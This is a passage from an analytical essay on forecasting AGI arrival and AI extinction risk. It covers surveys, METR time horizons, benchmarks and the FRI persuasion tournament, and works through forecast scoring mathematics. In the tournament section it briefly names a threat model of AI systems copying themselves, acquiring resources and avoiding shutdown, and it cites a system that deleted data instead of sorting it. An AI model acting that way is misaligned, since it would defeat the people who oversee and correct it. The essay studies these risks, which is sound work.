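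The philosopher Robert Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects this exercise and calls it folly to act on probabilities that don't rest on sound principles and recorded frequencies. He is right that "you never know" is no reason to close a collider. But officials who followed his rule could say nothing about the risk of a technology with no record, and they would still have to decide whether to allow it.

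Ord and colleagues wanted people outside physics to help assess the LHC. For high-stakes risks in general, they suggested that one team of experts try to assess the risk objectively while a second team plays devil's advocate and tries to show that there is a danger. The two teams would take turns criticizing each other's work. CERN went ahead based on its own review. The LHC's collisions have not caused a disaster, but that would also be the likely result if the risk had been 1 in 10,000.

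### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos faced a similar question about whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded in a report that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction. They allowed a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and said that more work was highly desirable. Kent finds their physics convincing, but notes that they gave no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one.

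In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, where this number could have come from. Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". He also said it was far too large.

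## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Unlike Compton's three in a million, AGI forecasts usually come with reasoning that others can at least check. Most forecasters give a timeline, which is a set of probabilities for different arrival dates. They quote its median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A timeline covers the arrival factor but not the harm factor.

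### Where the forecasts stand

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and their answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out. The survey probably also reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers.

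The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on mostly short-term questions. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), so without the condition her 50% date would be later.

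Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus has to settle each question by criteria that anyone can check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that these criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. They also report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that AGI will arrive in about 2030.

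| Forecasters | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
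| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" by the site's criteria | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" by the site's criteria | 2028 |

Differences in how AGI is defined explain only some of the spread in forecasts. FRI's definition leaves out physical work, which AI Impacts includes, so FRI's AGI should arrive first, but FRI's experts give a later date.

### Sixty-nine years between two questions

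In a 2023 AI Impacts survey with 2,778 participants, researchers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Oddly, they gave "full automation of labour" a 50% chance only by 2116. According to the definition quoted by VentureBeat, an occupation becomes fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers."

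An occupation is made up of tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, talks to patients and colleagues, and decides what to do about unclear results. If machines can do each of those tasks better and more cheaply, they can do the radiologist's job, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were asked when occupations would become automatable, which could happen long before employers replaced their workers. In the newer survey the gap is still 56 years, and the researchers who ran it say they don't know why it is so large. People may picture a whole job, including its difficult moments, and find it harder to imagine a machine doing all of it than doing each task separately.

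The wording of a question can move the experts' median by more than half a century, so people can cite the same survey to make AGI look close (2047) or remote (2116). AI Impacts also notes that individuals disagreed a lot on both questions.

The two sets of answers are closer together for the dates given a 10% chance. Researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. They gave full automation the same chance by 2037, only 14 years after the survey, even though their median date for it was remote.

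### Measuring progress in hours

Forecasters can extrapolate from measurements instead of relying on opinion. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. A system's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

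Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. It estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

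In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a system's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. The trend may have continued, sped up or flattened since then, but we can't tell which from this measure.

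Forecasters extrapolate anyway. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The horizon will reach that length in about ten months if it keeps doubling every 89 days, or in two years if it doubles every seven months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

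A system with a one-month horizon would still fall well short of a good employee, because it would fail at half of its month-long projects. If a job required four such projects in a row and each succeeded independently, the system would finish it about 6% of the time. METR also needs tasks that it can score, while much office work has no clear end point. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, although they believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

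By workers' ratings, AI was further along in 2024 than METR's figures suggest, and it has improved more slowly since. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. METR's horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was only an hour. If the trend holds, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, but only at "minimally sufficient quality", which is usually lower than employers want from a translator or an accountant.

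A steady trend could also speed up if AI takes over the work of improving AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does, which may not reflect how much it speeds up research. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need increasing automation just to maintain the present pace.

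Forecasters disagree about how large this effect will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but their careers and shares also depend on those systems.

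### Saturated tests, and whether AGI is already here

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, stop being useful even faster than METR's tasks. Researchers introduced MMLU in 2020 as a hard exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and so many models have since scored in the high 80s that their results hardly distinguish them.

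High scores can also be misleading. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

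ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to game. It puts a system into unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve without special training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains between moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Even the lower score is a large rise in six months. The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model, though a company using Astra could choose the better software.

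Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. By that definition, 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. But 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and that it needs such a breakthrough. The sample is small and the poll was online, so the exact shares don't mean much. Still, the poll shows that researchers who were given the same definition, and could look at the same systems, disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

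Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, disputed in September that Astra was AGI. It is hard to judge whether a system is AGI, partly because AI's abilities are uneven. A system may write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. One that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt to measure how close AI is, which divides human thinking into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and tests AI on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory.

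The definition of AGI affects the harm factor as well as the arrival date. If AGI already exists under a given definition, the arrival factor is 100%, and the chance of catastrophe equals the harm factor. But a system that only just meets a weak definition is presumably less able to cause a catastrophe than one that outperforms every professional, so a weaker definition should come with a lower harm factor. Taking the arrival date from Metaculus and the harm factor from an argument about superintelligence combines estimates for two different kinds of system.

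### How far to trust the methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods for RAND in early 2026 and found mainly that the evidence is weak. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, while the researchers directed the work and checked the facts and references.

AGI forecasts have no track record, because no AGI forecast that can be scored has reached its date yet. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has worked with the AI Futures Project and others to score forecasts of AI progress for 2025. Exercises like this will show who is good at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead, but that skill may not carry over to predicting AGI, as with the reputations for judgement that Knight discussed.

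There are also few independent forecasting models. The most influential, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computing the human brain does and then when developers could afford to train an AI system on a comparable scale. Its estimates of the brain's computing vary by factors of ten or more, depending on what one measures. The effect on the forecast date depends on how quickly developers increase the computing used to train leading AI systems. It has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by about four years. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the same error would move it by about 17 years. Critics have examined Cotra's assumptions, but nobody has systematically rebuilt and tested the model, as climate scientists do with theirs.

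*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, disputes the claim, based on FRI's panel, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to the post, FRI had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose it expects "rapid" to be a minority view, and may think the real chance of rapid progress is close to zero. The objection is good, but it doesn't affect FRI's separate estimates of when AGI will arrive.

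Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Gordon Moore noticed a regular increase in the number of components on a chip, and chipmakers then planned their research to keep up with it because those who fell behind would lose to competitors. Moore called the result more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast of AGI by 2030 attracts money and talent, but it may also alarm governments into slowing development. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the vagueness of AGI helps companies raise money, since investors can't check a promise when neither the system nor the date is defined. This is a good reason to discount the companies' confidence, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because a promise that nobody can check may still come true.

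Sarma and colleagues think one signal is robust: forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power. They say that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But it is unclear how independent the methods are. Forecasters on Metaculus can read the surveys and Cotra's report, and survey respondents, forecasters and modelers all saw the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the methods shifted in response to the same releases, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its result separately. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and companies share social circles and may make the same mistakes.

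### Which way forecasts have been wrong

Early forecasts of dramatic change tended to predict it too soon. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth in coal extraction was real, but it was too narrow a basis for that prediction. One analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Many of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

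AI Impacts' median forecast for AGI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, from 2061 to 2042. If researchers simply kept AGI at a comfortable distance, the date would have moved later as time passed. The recent medians do fit that pattern closely, at 24 years ahead in 2023 and 18 in 2024, but the 2016 median was 45 years ahead.

Most revisions since 2020 suggest that earlier forecasts put AGI too late. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's model gave a median of around 2050 in 2020, and analysts who ran it with newer data got about 2030. FRI says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed substantially underestimates progress. However, experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right about AGI if benchmarks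 are a poor guide to it.

Some forecast dates have moved later. Judging by Sarma and colleagues' figures, the Metaculus date was about 2030 in 2025, so it slipped by roughly three years before moving slightly earlier by July 2026. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was a decade away.

As in the asteroid case, if Metaculus forecasters knew that they would give AGI by 2030 a higher chance next year, they should raise it now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they were too slow to do this, but it could also come from a few large surprises that nobody could have foreseen. The reversals of 2025 show that the next surprise may move forecasts later, so the overall pattern doesn't establish that AGI will arrive earlier than today's forecasts.

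### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they predict text one piece at a time. In his view, they lack a model of the physical world, sensory experience and the ability to plan. He wants systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still considers language models "not a viable path". If he is right, METR's trend could continue for years without leading to AGI.

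LeCun's doubts about language models don't imply that AGI is improbable, because he expects a new method to produce it in about ten years. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

Marcus is more pessimistic. He thinks deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, can only improve so far. Other sceptics say these systems are unreliable on unfamiliar problems and handle cause and effect poorly. Data is also limited. By one estimate, developers will run out of good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim that current methods fail whenever a problem is new, though weaker evidence than the 99.9% figure suggests. It also doesn't show whether these methods can do a job that takes months and has no score. The sceptics' case would be easier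 to judge if they named in advance a task that they think these methods will never do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy slowly even if its abilities improve fast, because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses and somebody has to accept liability. American factories took decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. Economists seem to agree about the delay. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports a study in which economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI can finish years of research in days. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of working-age Americans in the labour force to fall only from about 62% to 59.3%.

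Slow adoption is a reason to expect AGI's economic effects later, but it gives little indication of when a company will first have such a system in its own data centre. The system could be dangerous there before it replaces any workers. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, their argument doesn't address concerns about what the first such system might do.

Fisher and Severini think that much of this dispute is about history, and that technical knowledge can't settle it. People who expect a transformation assume that technology keeps accelerating, while sceptics see progress levelling off in the same historical record. Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of argument on anyone who calls the transformation inevitable. That seems right, but a much weaker claim, such as a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, is enough to make it worth worrying about.

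### What a wide timeline implies

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a person thinks AGI is most likely decades away, with a median of 24 years, which is what the researchers gave in 2023. Suppose also that her timeline is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

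P(arrival within *t* years) = Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*)/σ),

where Φ has the same meaning as in the Moon calculation. With σ = 0.5 she is about two-thirds sure that AGI will take between 15 and 40 years. With σ = 1.0 the same confidence stretches from 9 years to 65.

| Median wait | σ | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.5 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 24 years | 1.0 | 6% | 19% |
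| 5 years | 0.5 | 50% | 92% |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 50% | 76% |

Between the first two rows, her median date stays the same and only her uncertainty grows. This makes her probability of AGI within five years nearly seventy times higher. It also raises her probability that AGI takes more than a century from 0.2% to about 8%.

For someone with a median of five years, the same doubt lowers the chance of AGI within ten years from 92% to 76%. Widening a forecast around the same median pulls the chance of arrival by any given date towards 50%, which raises it for dates before the median and lowers it for dates after. So a person can't conclude from "nobody knows when AGI will come" alone that it will come soon, or that it won't.

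Astronomers first gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a low chance of hitting Earth because Earth took up a tiny part of the long line of positions where the asteroid might pass. By contrast, AGI arriving "within ten years" covers every date from now until then. If the median arrival date is later than that, spreading the probability more widely around the same median raises the chance that AGI arrives within ten years.

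Both the width and the median of a timeline are judgements, though. Someone who doubts her median of 24 years may decide that 60 is more plausible, which with σ = 1.0 would cut her chance of AGI within ten years from 19% to about 4%. The log-normal curve also assumes that AGI will arrive eventually. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will, she should multiply every probability by 0.8, which reduces 19% to about 15%.

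The researchers' answers in 2023 imply a wider range of arrival dates than any timeline in the table. They gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027, about four years ahead, and a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years ahead. A log-normal curve through those two points has a σ of about 1.4, a 13% chance of arrival within five years and a 27% chance within ten. Quoting only the 2047 median leaves out this 27% chance of arrival by 2033.

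## A forecasting tournament and whether its numbers should guide policy

Most AGI forecasters predict only when it will arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked people how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and offered them money to persuade one another. Their answers ranged from almost zero to more than 10%, and changed little over four months of argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these numbers.

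### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, says the participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. FRI gave prizes for the quality of those reasons as well as for accuracy.

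A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded, and few participants will be alive in 2100 to be rewarded for correctly forecasting survival. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions that won't be resolved in time to score the forecasts. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and FRI scored her on how accurate those predictions were. The idea is that careful people who think hard get closer to the truth, so a participant has to think hard to predict their answers. But she can also do well by knowing her colleagues. Superforecasters beat the experts at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members talk to each other a lot.

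The table gives the median forecasts. "Extinction" means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
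| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and people within each group disagreed even more. Only 29 AI experts answered the question. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave probabilities too close to zero to read on a graph.

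Even the superforecasters thought AI much more likely than natural dangers to cause human extinction by 2100. They put the chance of extinction from causes that humans have no part in at 0.0043%, about a ninetieth of their figure for AI. Their figure for nuclear weapons was 0.074%. But they thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%).

After the tournament, FRI asked some of the participants about the harm factor more directly. The superforecasters in this group gave a median 0.225% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% × 1% already makes 0.225%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which by the same reasoning allows at most a one in three chance of AGI by 2070. So the superforecasters' low figure came partly from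 doubting that AGI would arrive soon and partly from doubting that it would kill everyone if it did.

The two groups agreed much more about what to do. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, and both groups gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody was spending anything yet, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

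### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in forecasts puzzling if participants were patiently weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be. The first finding has another explanation, though, because someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years.

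The format may also have discouraged persuasion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained that the written exchanges were slow. One had spent about 90 minutes on one early forecast about pandemics, and by the time anyone replied to his notes he had forgotten his reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

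FRI tested some of these explanations in the spring of 2023 with a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They had eight weeks to read, argue and hold video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, namely that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4.

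Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement. FRI also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points.

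It would close so little because the sceptics didn't expect a worrying answer. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. As with the asteroid, today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability, so if METR finds nothing, the sceptics' estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. Looking for more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and collected 75 questions about AI risk.

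The two sides hardly disagreed about the arrival factor. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of arrival gives a harm factor of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. These figures are rough, since AI that arrives in 2095 has little time to do harm by 2100, but on these figures almost all of the disagreement is about the harm factor.

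Much of that disagreement was about speed. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in human well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't settle which reference class to use, the same dispute Alexander described in his reply to Cowen.

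Many of FRI's sceptics about AI risk still found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that policy should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both figures "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate the forecasts were. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

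| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, which tests reading of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four misses give some reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the support is limited. All four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be. They also concern what AI can do, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about mathematics competitions but still right about whether AI will kill anyone. The forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general, either. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost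 $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. FRI found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the results don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. The next large batch of answers comes in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

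### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but think its results should have no influence on policy. They argue that a government that restricts people has to explain why, and if it relies on a probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. A forecaster who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, since people can take the odds or leave them. Their example of a restriction is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden particular companies and users, who could reasonably ask what the danger is and how anyone knows.

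Narayanan and Kapoor then consider the possible sources of a probability described in an earlier section, and argue that none works for extinction from AI. They say it has no reference class, and don't think the ones people have proposed (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths) provide any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

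The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that the parts of the scenario have precedents even though the whole does not. AI already surpasses people in narrow fields such as chess, which is some evidence about whether it will surpass them generally. Developers have already built systems that pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. And humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson proposes using such precedents to estimate the probability of each part, then multiplying the estimates.

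He is right that the precedents are evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. But the precedents give little guidance on which numbers to multiply. If a fair reader could put each of the three parts anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere between 0.1% and 73%. That range excludes one in a billion, but it includes most of the estimates in dispute.

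Forecasters also have no theory for calculating the danger from AI, because unlike an asteroid's path, it depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even a good estimate of how much computing AGI needs, which models like Cotra's are meant to provide, would not show how likely we are to lose control of it.

The remaining basis for the forecasts is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons of the tournament's participants and found speculation that anyone might offer. Participants suggested, for example, that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. Estimates from the highest quarter of the AI experts were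 at least 100 times those from the lowest quarter of the superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to convince each other.

### Can a track record expose an inflated forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her estimate. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens were about to land, they say, her record wouldn't make us believe her. They also argue mathematically that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates rare dangers.

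Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F always gives the true probability *p* of an event, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion before F had the same chance of a better average Brier score.

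The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. G's forecast differs from F's only when *p* is below 0.01, and on such a question it costs G an average of (0.01 − *p*)². Over all questions, F's average advantage is

∫ (0.01 − *p*)² d*p* from 0 to 0.01 = 0.01³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. By the same kind of calculation, F's average advantage on this score is about 0.01²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

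Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's average then depends on luck with her own questions, and this luck swamps F's tiny advantage. If σ² is the variance of the score on one question and *d* is F's advantage, the number of questions each must answer is

*N* = 1.645² × 2σ²/*d*²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95%. The variance is about 0.04 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic score, so *N* is about 2 trillion and 2 billion. On their own assumptions, then, Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score is too low.

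But a tournament gives everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on 99 questions in 100, and all the luck on those questions cancels out. Only the variance of the difference between their scores matters. Calling it *v*,

*N* = 1.645² × *v*/*d*².

For the logarithmic score *v* is about 0.01²/4, and for the Brier score about 0.01⁴/3. That gives

logarithmic: 2.71 × (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)/(2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 108,000
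Brier: 2.71 × (3.3 × 10⁻⁹)/(3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 81,000.

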